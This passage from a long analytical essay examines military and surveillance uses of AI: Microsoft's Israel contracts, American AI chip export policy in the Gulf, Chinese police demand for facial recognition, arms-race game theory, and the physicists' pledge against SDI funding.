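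Israel reacted to Microsoft very differently than the Pentagon did to Anthropic. It moved work to other suppliers but kept buying Microsoft's software, and in May 2026 both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale. Two other large suppliers were already forbidden to refuse, so Israel had less need to punish Microsoft for refusing.

### The case for supplying an ally

Defenders of these contracts see them as ordinary support for an American ally that faces real attacks. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Cybersecurity protects Israeli civilians as well as soldiers. *Amnesty's War on Israel Joins Its War on Technology*, by the pro-Israel advocacy group NGO Monitor, argues that critics of face recognition ignore terrorism and the ways technology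 can make security less intrusive. For instance, a camera that recognises a commuter might spare them a long search. Israel's military says that it follows international law and that its agreements with companies are legally supervised. In the defenders' view, an elected government should decide how to defend its people without being overruled by a foreign company.

Critics answer that Unit 8200 was recording a whole population that lives under Israeli military control and mostly can't vote in Israeli elections, so the argument from democracy doesn't work for the people recorded. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territories is unlawful, which critics take as a reason not to help maintain it. The recordings are a stronger candidate for the term "imperial use" than most military AI, though Israel's defenders would say the recordings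 are meant to stop attacks, not to dominate anyone.

The defence is convincing for cybersecurity and the search for hostages, but weaker for the archive of calls. The claim that the archive saved lives by preventing attacks comes from people who worked on it, and no public evidence shows how many of those attacks Israel could have prevented by monitoring suspects alone. Microsoft made roughly the same distinction when it kept the cybersecurity work and ended services it linked to mass surveillance.

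Critics disagree about whether that is enough. IHRB thinks Microsoft need not stop its other business in Israel unless that business risks making the company complicit in international crimes. A coalition of legal groups thinks the business already carries that risk, and in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) it warned Microsoft for a second time that the company's remaining contracts were probably contributing substantially to Israeli violations of international law.

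## American AI exports and the argument about empire

Israel's archive of phone calls raised the question of empire because a state was recording a population under its military control. Most buyers of American AI exports are friendly governments that want the technology, and much of it is for civilian use. But the exports still raise the question, because a country that controls the supply of AI chips might be able to dominate people abroad without using its army. Whether the United States is doing so depends on the terms of its deals, which have changed several times since 2025.

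### Complete packages of American AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of "full-stack" AI, meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) aims for worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and continued American "technological dominance".

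The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the rules in April. Companies have to form groups that can supply hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications for fields such as health, farming or defence. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and the model's owner should normally be at least 51 percent American. Members and subcontractors can't be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

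American diplomats then offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. The companies may get faster export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders, which according to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* include the Export-Import Bank. But an approved package is not guaranteed a licence or a loan, so the US government can still block any particular sale.

The programme started slowly, with delays and some confusion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced that the programme had received 78 applications by July. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) From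 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

The list shows only what companies hope to sell. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the government could end up approving deals the industry would have pursued anyway. If so, the programme gives Washington little new power.

### Chip licences and the Gulf

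Washington's strongest control is over chips, because the most advanced ones are American designs and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may receive them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers with different access. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, Gulf governments negotiated their own deals.

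The United Arab Emirates has obtained the best terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it into a more favoured group of countries. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld (2026) reported that the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and American companies there such as Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licences for AI chips. The change also eased exports of military equipment and satellites, and Freifeld linked it to the country's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

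"Licence-free" overstates the change. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the exceptions apply only to recipients the bureau has approved by name. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says that approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. The two companies therefore got less than nine months of assured access.

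Qatar's agreement is newer and more limited. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The operators must secure the buildings, control remote access and check who their customers are, and the bureau will monitor them.

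A week earlier, the United States had tightened another part of its export rules. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that gives such companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers changes of use after the sale, so a data centre in Jakarta that bought chips to serve local banks, for example, couldn't freely rent them to a large Chinese customer.

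The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. A qualifying American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can obtain chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American companies may be easier to police, which would justify some difference in treatment, but the exemption still gives them an advantage over local companies.

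### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June 2026. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but Bean thinks it has better prospects than similar groups.

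American officials describe Pax Silica as protection against coercion. The State Department called it "positive-sum" in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said its members "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. China's control of many critical minerals gives the members good reason to worry. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, also sees Pax Silica as the front end of the effort to promote American technology, and notes that others call it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply. The name also suggests empire. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that it echoes the Pax Romana, the peace that Rome imposed on its empire.

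Joining an American AI pact gives a country limited protection from American restrictions. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a "common understanding" of which AI technologies need safeguarding and proposes five working groups (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). The nine included Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and Israel (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). On the same day, the Commerce Department released the rule that put Singapore under the new licence requirement.

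### Three theories of AI and empire

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the theory of data colonialism in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies now treat human life as a raw material by turning what people do into data, much as colonial powers took land, labour and minerals. People accept tracking so that they can use a phone or keep a job, and the company that collects the data keeps most of the value. They think this serves the same economic purpose as colonialism, taking resources on a scale that allows a new form of capitalism to grow, though they don't claim that it repeats colonial violence. But in their account companies do this to people in Ohio as well as Kenya, so the theory is better at explaining the power of companies than the domination of one country by another.

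*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, pays more attention to inequality between countries. It draws on the idea of coloniality, the survival of colonial patterns of power after independence. It describes companies that test risky systems where legal protections are weak and send badly paid labelling work to poorer countries, while rich countries write most of the rules for AI. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before its methods caused a scandal in the West. Mohamed and Isaac, who worked at DeepMind, and Png want to reform AI research, partly by having researchers learn from the communities their systems affect.

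Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes AI companies as empires. Hao argues that these companies claim resources that aren't theirs, such as artists' work, and exploit the people who label their data. She also argues that they employ or fund many of the researchers who might otherwise check their claims, and that they justify their growth as necessary to stop a worse empire from winning. That last justification closely resembles the American case for exports, with China as the worse empire. Hao's focus on companies fits export policy less well, because Nvidia would sell to many more buyers if Washington let it.

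### What would count as evidence

The word "empire" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may be no help with the others.

The first claim is that companies extract data and labour. Evidence of low wages is not enough to support it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for work in Kenya that included labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that its rate also covered other costs. To judge whether this was exploitation, one would want to know what else the workers could have earned in Nairobi, whether they knew what they would have to read, and how much Sama kept as profit. For data, one would want to know what leaves the country, who agreed to that and who earns money from it.

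The Gulf agreements are poor evidence of extraction, since Qatar is paying for chips it wants. A better candidate is the "economic security zone" for minerals that the United States and Kazakhstan plan to set up under Pax Silica, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Whether the zone is extractive will depend heavily on its terms, particularly who owns the ore and whether Kazakhstan gets to refine it.

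Dependence on infrastructure is easier to measure, by listing the services that would stop if the supplier withdrew and estimating how long they would take to replace. A hospital that could change its transcription software over a weekend isn't seriously dependent on the supplier, but a government that runs its tax, court and hospital systems on one foreign cloud would be.

Coercive power requires more than leverage over a customer, because a supplier may never use that leverage. Good evidence of coercion would be a demand, a threat to withhold supply, and a change in policy that the customer wouldn't otherwise have made. The case of G42, an Emirati company, comes close. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. G42 benefited from the choice, since Microsoft invested $1.5 billion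 in it the following April, but American pressure had affected which suppliers it could use in its own country.

The claim that exports impose American values has the weakest support. Trump's order aims to spread American "governance models", but the programme's rules mostly concern ownership and security. They also allow security standards "comparable" to American ones where these suit the buyer's market. A contract that made a buyer adopt American rules on speech or privacy would prove the claim. So would a model that gave American answers to questions about local law and that the buyer could not retrain. Nothing in the published terms suggests that Gulf monarchies buying American chips have to accept American ideas about free speech.

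### The Qatar agreement in numbers

The Commerce Department values the chips for Qatar at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion, each chip costs about $67,000 or more, so the total probably includes the servers that house them.

Suppose deliveries run at 12,000 chips a month from December 2026 to December 2028. After a year, Qatar rejects an American demand, perhaps over flights from the American air base at Al Udeid, and Washington stops approving exports. It might also use sanctions to make American data-centre operators stop serving Qatari customers.

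| | Promised | Delivered after a year | Left for Qatari customers if American operators also cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAI | 100,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| American operators | 200,000 | 96,000 | 0 |
| Total | 300,000 | 144,000 | 48,000 |

Qatari customers would have 16 percent of the chips the agreement promised. QAI's machines would keep working, probably for years, but QAI would struggle to replace them with anything as good. The division of ownership matters as much as the total, because QAI would be much worse off if it had only rented computing from American companies and much better off if it owned all 300,000 chips.

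Qatar could also put pressure on Washington. It hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, and the Commerce Department links the chips to an economic partnership worth, by the department's estimate, at least $1.2 trillion. Such totals include promises that may never be kept, but even a tenth of this one would be $120 billion. A poor country with no gas and no American base would have far less to bargain with, so the harshest effects of American control are probably felt outside the Gulf.

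### Commerce or conquest

Defenders of the exports can point out that Qatar and the Emirates sought the chips without being conquered, and will gain computing power that few countries have. Buyers can also resist. Allies' protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Emirates later won terms that most countries lack. The programme's rules favour proposals for markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, which would make little sense if buyers had no alternative.

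China is a stronger alternative to American suppliers for models than for chips. Anyone can download its best open models, so Washington can't easily use the supply of models as leverage. Chinese companies have had more trouble matching Nvidia's most advanced chips, partly because of American controls on chip-making equipment. China also exports surveillance technology, so a buyer that turns to it may simply give China similar leverage.

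In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Victorian Britain often preferred informal control, through trade and finance, to ruling a place directly. Their argument makes it reasonable to ask whether chip licences could also be a form of imperial control, even though they involve no conquest. But not every condition of sale is imperial. Requiring QAI to protect its data centre from theft is ordinary caution about a sensitive product, whereas using the next shipment to dictate Qatar's foreign policy would be imperial. The licence exemption for American cloud companies in Malaysia falls between the two, because it is a commercial privilege that the Malaysian government didn't grant.

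The argument that buyers choose these deals is also incomplete. The rulers of Qatar and the Emirates agreed to them, but most residents are foreign workers with no vote. If a Gulf government used American chips to watch those workers, that could be a grave abuse, and the American suppliers would be partly responsible. But "imperial" would be a poor description unless Washington had directed the surveillance, because the government would be dominating people in its own territory.

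### Does sovereign AI reduce dependence?

Many governments now fund what they call sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres and companies under national control. QAI and G42 are Gulf examples. The American export programme makes some room for the idea. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" may supply the main hardware or the model in a package, but only for its home country. A French champion could use this exception to serve France, for example, but not to lead a package for Morocco.

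A country that controls one layer of its AI often still depends on foreign companies for the others. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-40B, one of the Emirates' best-known models, on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Singapore's state-backed AI programme built versions of its SEA-LION model on models from Google and Meta, and in 2025 it released one built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. That made SEA-LION less reliant on American models, but its developers now depended partly on Alibaba continuing to release good models.

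Sovereign AI is still an improvement on renting everything. A supplier can cut off a cloud service in an afternoon, but a country's own chips will run for years, and nobody can take back a model it has downloaded. Sovereign AI therefore delays the effects of a cutoff more than it makes a country independent. For a small country, the cheapest protection is probably to keep a copy of a good open model and enough of its own chips to run essential services through a dispute. Training a national frontier model would cost far more, and the country would still need the US government's permission to buy the best chips for it.

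## Chinese state buyers and the growth of facial recognition

In the 2010s Chinese police departments bought large amounts of facial recognition software, and their suppliers then developed more products for police and private customers. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, later joined by Andrew Kao, studied whether the police contracts caused this growth. Their work is some of the strongest evidence that a state buyer can steer AI, although it concerns facial recognition rather than frontier models. China is also central to the argument that American restraint would only give a rival the advantage.

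### Police data and commercial software

To train a facial recognition system, a company needs many images of the same people from different angles. Chinese police collect such images with street cameras, and a company that wins a police contract may gain access to them. The company could train a program to follow a suspect from one camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether access to police data led companies to develop more commercial products.

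The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, searched for them in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 public security contracts. Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could also count each company's products. They sorted 13,000 products by hand according to the intended customer, and trained a neural network to sort the rest.

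Companies with police contracts might do better than others simply because the police choose good companies. The economists therefore compared police contracts with each other. They called a contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture (a large administrative area) with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median. They compared each company's output before and after its first contract.

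After adjustment for general trends, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial software products three years later, and companies with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of what the companies had produced before, is the estimated effect of the extra police data. The estimated effect on government software was larger, at 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent.

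Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital to begin with. But their output had not been growing faster before the contracts, and the result held when the economists allowed for age, funding and earlier production. It also held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a company's home province. But the number of cameras only approximates the data a company received, because the economists couldn't see which images it got or whether it reused them. Their neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72 percent of the time, and a count of products doesn't show how good they were.

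### Using the weather to separate cause from correlation

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined why the police were buying facial recognition. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 to police purchases in the same prefecture. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

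Something else, such as an economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the spending, so the economists used the weather. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it gives the police little other reason to change how much software they buy. Looking only at unrest predicted by local weather and protests elsewhere in China, the economists found a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also hurt the local economy, but accounting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

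The software seems to have reduced unrest. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that usually encouraged unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought more cameras, the weather's effect fell by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce it, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Police departments that bought more AI also hired fewer people and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

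Companies benefited too. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of them were commercial. The economists also found a difference of about ten products when they compared these companies with others that won contracts from non-police bodies in similarly restless places. That difference fell to about four, and was no longer statistically significant, when they controlled for company size and contract value. They argue, reasonably, that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure. A version of the analysis using unrest predicted from the weather also gave a difference of about four products, and that result was statistically significant. The size of the effect is still less certain than the estimate of ten products alone would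 imply.

The data cover only facial recognition, which is their biggest gap as evidence about the direction of AI. The economists looked for losses among facial recognition companies without contracts and found none, but these data would not show it if engineers had left medical imaging to work on police software. The studies show that police demand expanded facial recognition, but not what other kinds of AI would have grown without that demand.

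Facial recognition may also be unusually easy for a state to influence because the state owns so much of the data. Developers train language models largely on text and code from the internet, so a police contract would give them less data that they couldn't get elsewhere. Armies do have their own data, so a state is more likely to influence frontier AI in this way when companies adapt a model for a military customer than during pre-training.

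### Exports to autocracies

Police contracts may also have helped Chinese companies sell abroad. In restless prefectures, companies whose first contract came from the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those whose first came from another public body. That estimated increase is larger than the share of companies with such police contracts that exported anything between 2014 and 2021, which was only 1 percent. This is probably because the estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups may account for most of it.

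Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. After accounting for trade in other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, but not from the United States, in years of unrest.

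Elections tended to become less fair in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The economists don't claim that the software caused this, since a government tightening its control might buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. The data come largely from company announcements, which could miss sensitive deals, and include prices for only about 5 percent of the recorded deals.

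### Why demand changes what companies invent

The theory of directed technical change helps explain these results. The lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016) present its simplest form, in which companies develop whichever technology promises more profit. A technology is more profitable if its products sell at a higher price (the price effect) or if more customers can use it (the market-size effect).

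Suppose a company can afford to develop a police tool or a shop tool, but not both, and each would cost the same to develop. It expects to sell the police tool to 20 departments for $60,000 each, or the shop tool to 300 shops for $5,000 each. The shop tool would bring in $1.5 million and the police tool $1.2 million, so the company builds the shop tool. If protests lead another ten departments to want the police tool, that tool's expected revenue rises to $1.8 million and the company switches to it. The company would also switch if the original 20 departments would pay $80,000 each, or $1.6 million in total.

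The two effects can also work against each other. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, considers inventions that help different factors of production, such as skilled and unskilled workers. If the number of skilled workers doubles, tools made for them have more users. But the goods those workers produce become more plentiful and so cheaper, which makes the tools less profitable. Which effect is larger depends on how easily one kind of worker can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With existing technology held fixed, doubling the number of skilled workers multiplies the relative profit from tools for them by 2 to the power of (σ − 1)/σ, which is a rise of about 41 percent if σ is 2 and a fall of 50 percent if σ is 0.5.

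In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested the market-size effect in the drug industry. As the American population aged, the number of potential customers grew for some drugs and shrank for others, and companies introduced more new drugs in the growing markets.

A company choosing between a facial recognition tool for police and one for shops may be able to build both if images and algorithms from the police project make the shop tool much cheaper to develop. An earlier version of *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* included a directed technical change model to study how such sharing affects the wider economy. In a summary of that work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) wrote that a state's interest in surveillance can align with promoting AI innovation, possibly at the expense of privacy.

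### Could policy steer AI elsewhere?

If police demand can expand surveillance AI, other kinds of demand might do the same for other kinds of AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology companies put too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers, and that governments could steer them towards tools that make workers more useful. They point to renewable energy, where public pressure and government support helped make solar and wind power cheap.

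*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) found that when fuel prices were 10 percent higher, companies filed about 10 percent more car patents for clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid engines, and about 6 percent fewer for combustion engines. Companies also tended to stick with the kind of technology they had worked on before. That is a reason to act early, because a company that has spent ten years on surveillance will find it easiest to invent more surveillance technology.

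The comparison with AI is weaker in a few ways. A government can tax carbon by the tonne, but it has no similar unit for harmful surveillance. Electric and petrol engines are different products, whereas a shop and a police force can use the same facial recognition algorithm, so a subsidy for the commercial version could improve the police version too. Drivers will accept an electric car if it gets them to work, but a better cancer scanner doesn't help police identify protesters. Governments are also often the customers for surveillance and weapons, which gives them little reason to tax either.

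Public data may be a more promising tool than a tax. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government health records and satellite data could encourage innovation much as police video did. For example, a health service could let companies train diagnostic tools on its scans, which would expand medical AI without banning anything. But patients may not want companies to use their records, and giving data only to chosen companies could keep out competitors. Sharing public data also wouldn't stop the police from buying facial recognition.

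### Military-civil fusion

China's armed forces also draw on civilian technology. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the 2010s. Under this policy, the government encourages companies, universities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to share technology, people and facilities. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to treat any Chinese AI company as a possible military supplier. But the policy's existence doesn't show how well it works, and China's state-owned arms companies have good reason to keep newcomers out.

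In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties were still the leading suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were newer kinds of supplier with no reported state ownership. One of the most successful was iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of the speech recognition company iFlytek. The PLA doesn't publish its most secret contracts, so the real mix of suppliers could be different.

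The PLA has also shown interest in particular language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. A tender shows what a military unit wanted to buy, but not whether it received a working system.

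Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the PLA doesn't need the company's consent to use them, just as Chinese developers didn't need Meta's consent to build ChatBIT. DeepSeek's engineers would therefore achieve little by refusing to help, even if they could refuse safely. In both China and the United States, a company that releases a model openly gives up most of the control that a usage policy is supposed to provide.

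### The argument from rivalry

Many supporters of American military AI argue that restraint by one country only gives another the advantage. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* applies similar reasoning to trade. It says American support for exporters may include discouraging "burdensome foreign regulation", which treats even other countries' rules as obstacles in the competition with China.

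The military version depends on four claims: that a lead in AI brings a real military advantage, that China is willing to pursue that lead whatever the United States does, that American restraint would leave the United States worse off, and that the two countries cannot make an agreement that each could check.

AI brings more advantage in some uses than in others. Faster targeting software, such as Maven, and better missile defence could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Recording Americans' phone calls would do much less to stop a Chinese missile. Rivalry with China is therefore a stronger reason to accept some military uses of AI than to accept a standard that allows any lawful use.

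The facial recognition studies partly support the claim that China will go ahead whatever the United States does. Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their own prefectures, and American policy had no obvious influence on those purchases. But this also means that American companies could not have prevented them by selling more surveillance software. China's military decisions are probably less independent of American policy, because the PLA follows American weapons programmes closely. An American programme meant as a response to China could give Chinese generals a reason to ask for more money.

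Restraint by American companies doesn't explain why China's facial recognition exports tilt towards autocracies, though individual customers may have switched to Chinese suppliers because of it. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in the export data had policies restricting sales of the technology. IBM restricted sales by type of regime, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments, and Google stopped selling to governments. China's tilt was already present, though smaller, in deals made before the first of these policies in 2018. American exports, if anything, leaned more towards mature democracies before the policies than after.

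Chinese facial recognition companies gained partly because the police gave them access to video of the public. To give American companies the same advantage, the US government would have had to film its own citizens on a similar scale, a harm that is easy to overlook when the competition is called a "race". The competition can also harm other countries. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) discusses subsidies and export controls as policies that may help one country at its neighbours' expense.

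### What arms-race theory says about holding back

Whether restraint makes sense depends partly on what each side most wants. Suppose the United States and China are each deciding whether to deploy drones that choose their own targets. Each country likes it best when neither deploys them, which is worth 4 points. Deploying them alone is worth 3, both deploying is worth 2, and being the only one without them is worth 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A country certain that the other will hold back should hold back too, but one that seriously fears the other will deploy should deploy as well.

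If p is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. If inspections raised each country's confidence in the other's restraint from 50 to 80 percent, the best choice for both would therefore change from deploying to holding back.

Now suppose deploying alone is worth 5 points instead of 3, because it would win a war. Deploying is then better whatever the other country does, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. The countries would need penalties for cheating, or a way to respond before the cheater gained much. People who argue from rivalry usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. They may be right about some weapons, but they need to show it for each one, since a government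 can mistake an assurance game for a dilemma by thinking the worst of its rival.

Racing can be dangerous for the winner too. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can develop powerful AI faster by taking less care. In the model, teams take more risks when they regard a rival's victory as a disaster, and a careless winner can cause a catastrophe for everyone. The model concerns AI far more powerful than a targeting tool, but the same pressure could lead an army to deploy drones before testing them properly.

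Governments have also overestimated the rivals they were racing against. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead.

The history of restraint gives some support to both sides. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries then joined a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. This supports those who distrust agreements that nobody can check, although the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it isn't clear that its restraint did it any military harm. President Kennedy's decision in June 1963 to suspend atmospheric nuclear tests turned out better. Within two months, the United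 States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such tests, and other countries could detect violations from a distance.

Inspection made deeper arms cuts possible. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. AI would be harder to inspect. An engineer can copy a model in minutes, and a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Large data centres are easier to find, so limits on training might be easier to check than limits on use.

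China and the United States reached one small agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither government had much to gain from breaking the promise, since an AI that started a nuclear war by mistake would also endanger the country that used it.

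## Researchers and engineers who refused military work

Scientists and engineers organised against military work long before Google's employees protested against Project Maven in 2018. Some refused research money, and some threatened to boycott a university. Others wrote rules into their universities' constitutions limiting work to civilian purposes, and arms workers in Britain designed other products for their company to make instead. Most of the work they opposed went ahead.

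### The pledge against Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics called it Star Wars. The Pentagon wanted sensors to find Soviet missiles in flight, and interceptors and beam weapons to destroy them. In 1985, when its SDI office began recruiting university scientists, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drew up a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

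The text, published by the American Physical Society (APS), gives a political reason for refusing. The government wanted prestigious universities to take part because that would help win support in Congress. A researcher who accepted the money would therefore lend a university's name to a programme that the signatories considered dangerous and scientifically dubious. A refusal could weaken the programme's reputation even if someone else took the grant and the research continued.

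By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signatories included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, who had helped start the pledge at Illinois, later counted 21 Nobel laureates among nearly 7,000 signatories.

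That same spring, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent. But 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work the pledge asked university scientists to refuse. Many physicists apparently agreed with the signatories that the shield was a bad idea but saw no harm in studying it.

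The Pentagon said the pledge would make no difference. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, told reporters that most signatories worked in fields the programme didn't need. *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, in the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the office received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Even if two-thirds of those applicants had joined the boycott, the office would have had more than three proposals for every grant. According to Physics Today, Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts.

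Staff at industrial and government laboratories had less freedom to refuse, because turning down an SDI project could mean resigning. Some wrote to Congress instead, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. About 90 scientists, including the physicist John Wheeler, joined a committee that supported SDI. They argued that opposing the programme so early was unscientific and that defending people from nuclear attack made moral sense.

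Each side accused the other of pressuring researchers. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signatories' worries about SDI but thought academics shouldn't press their colleagues to refuse money for political reasons. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. A university vice-president believed they had realised it would set a dangerous precedent. Meanwhile Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators he didn't want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, "even for basic research".

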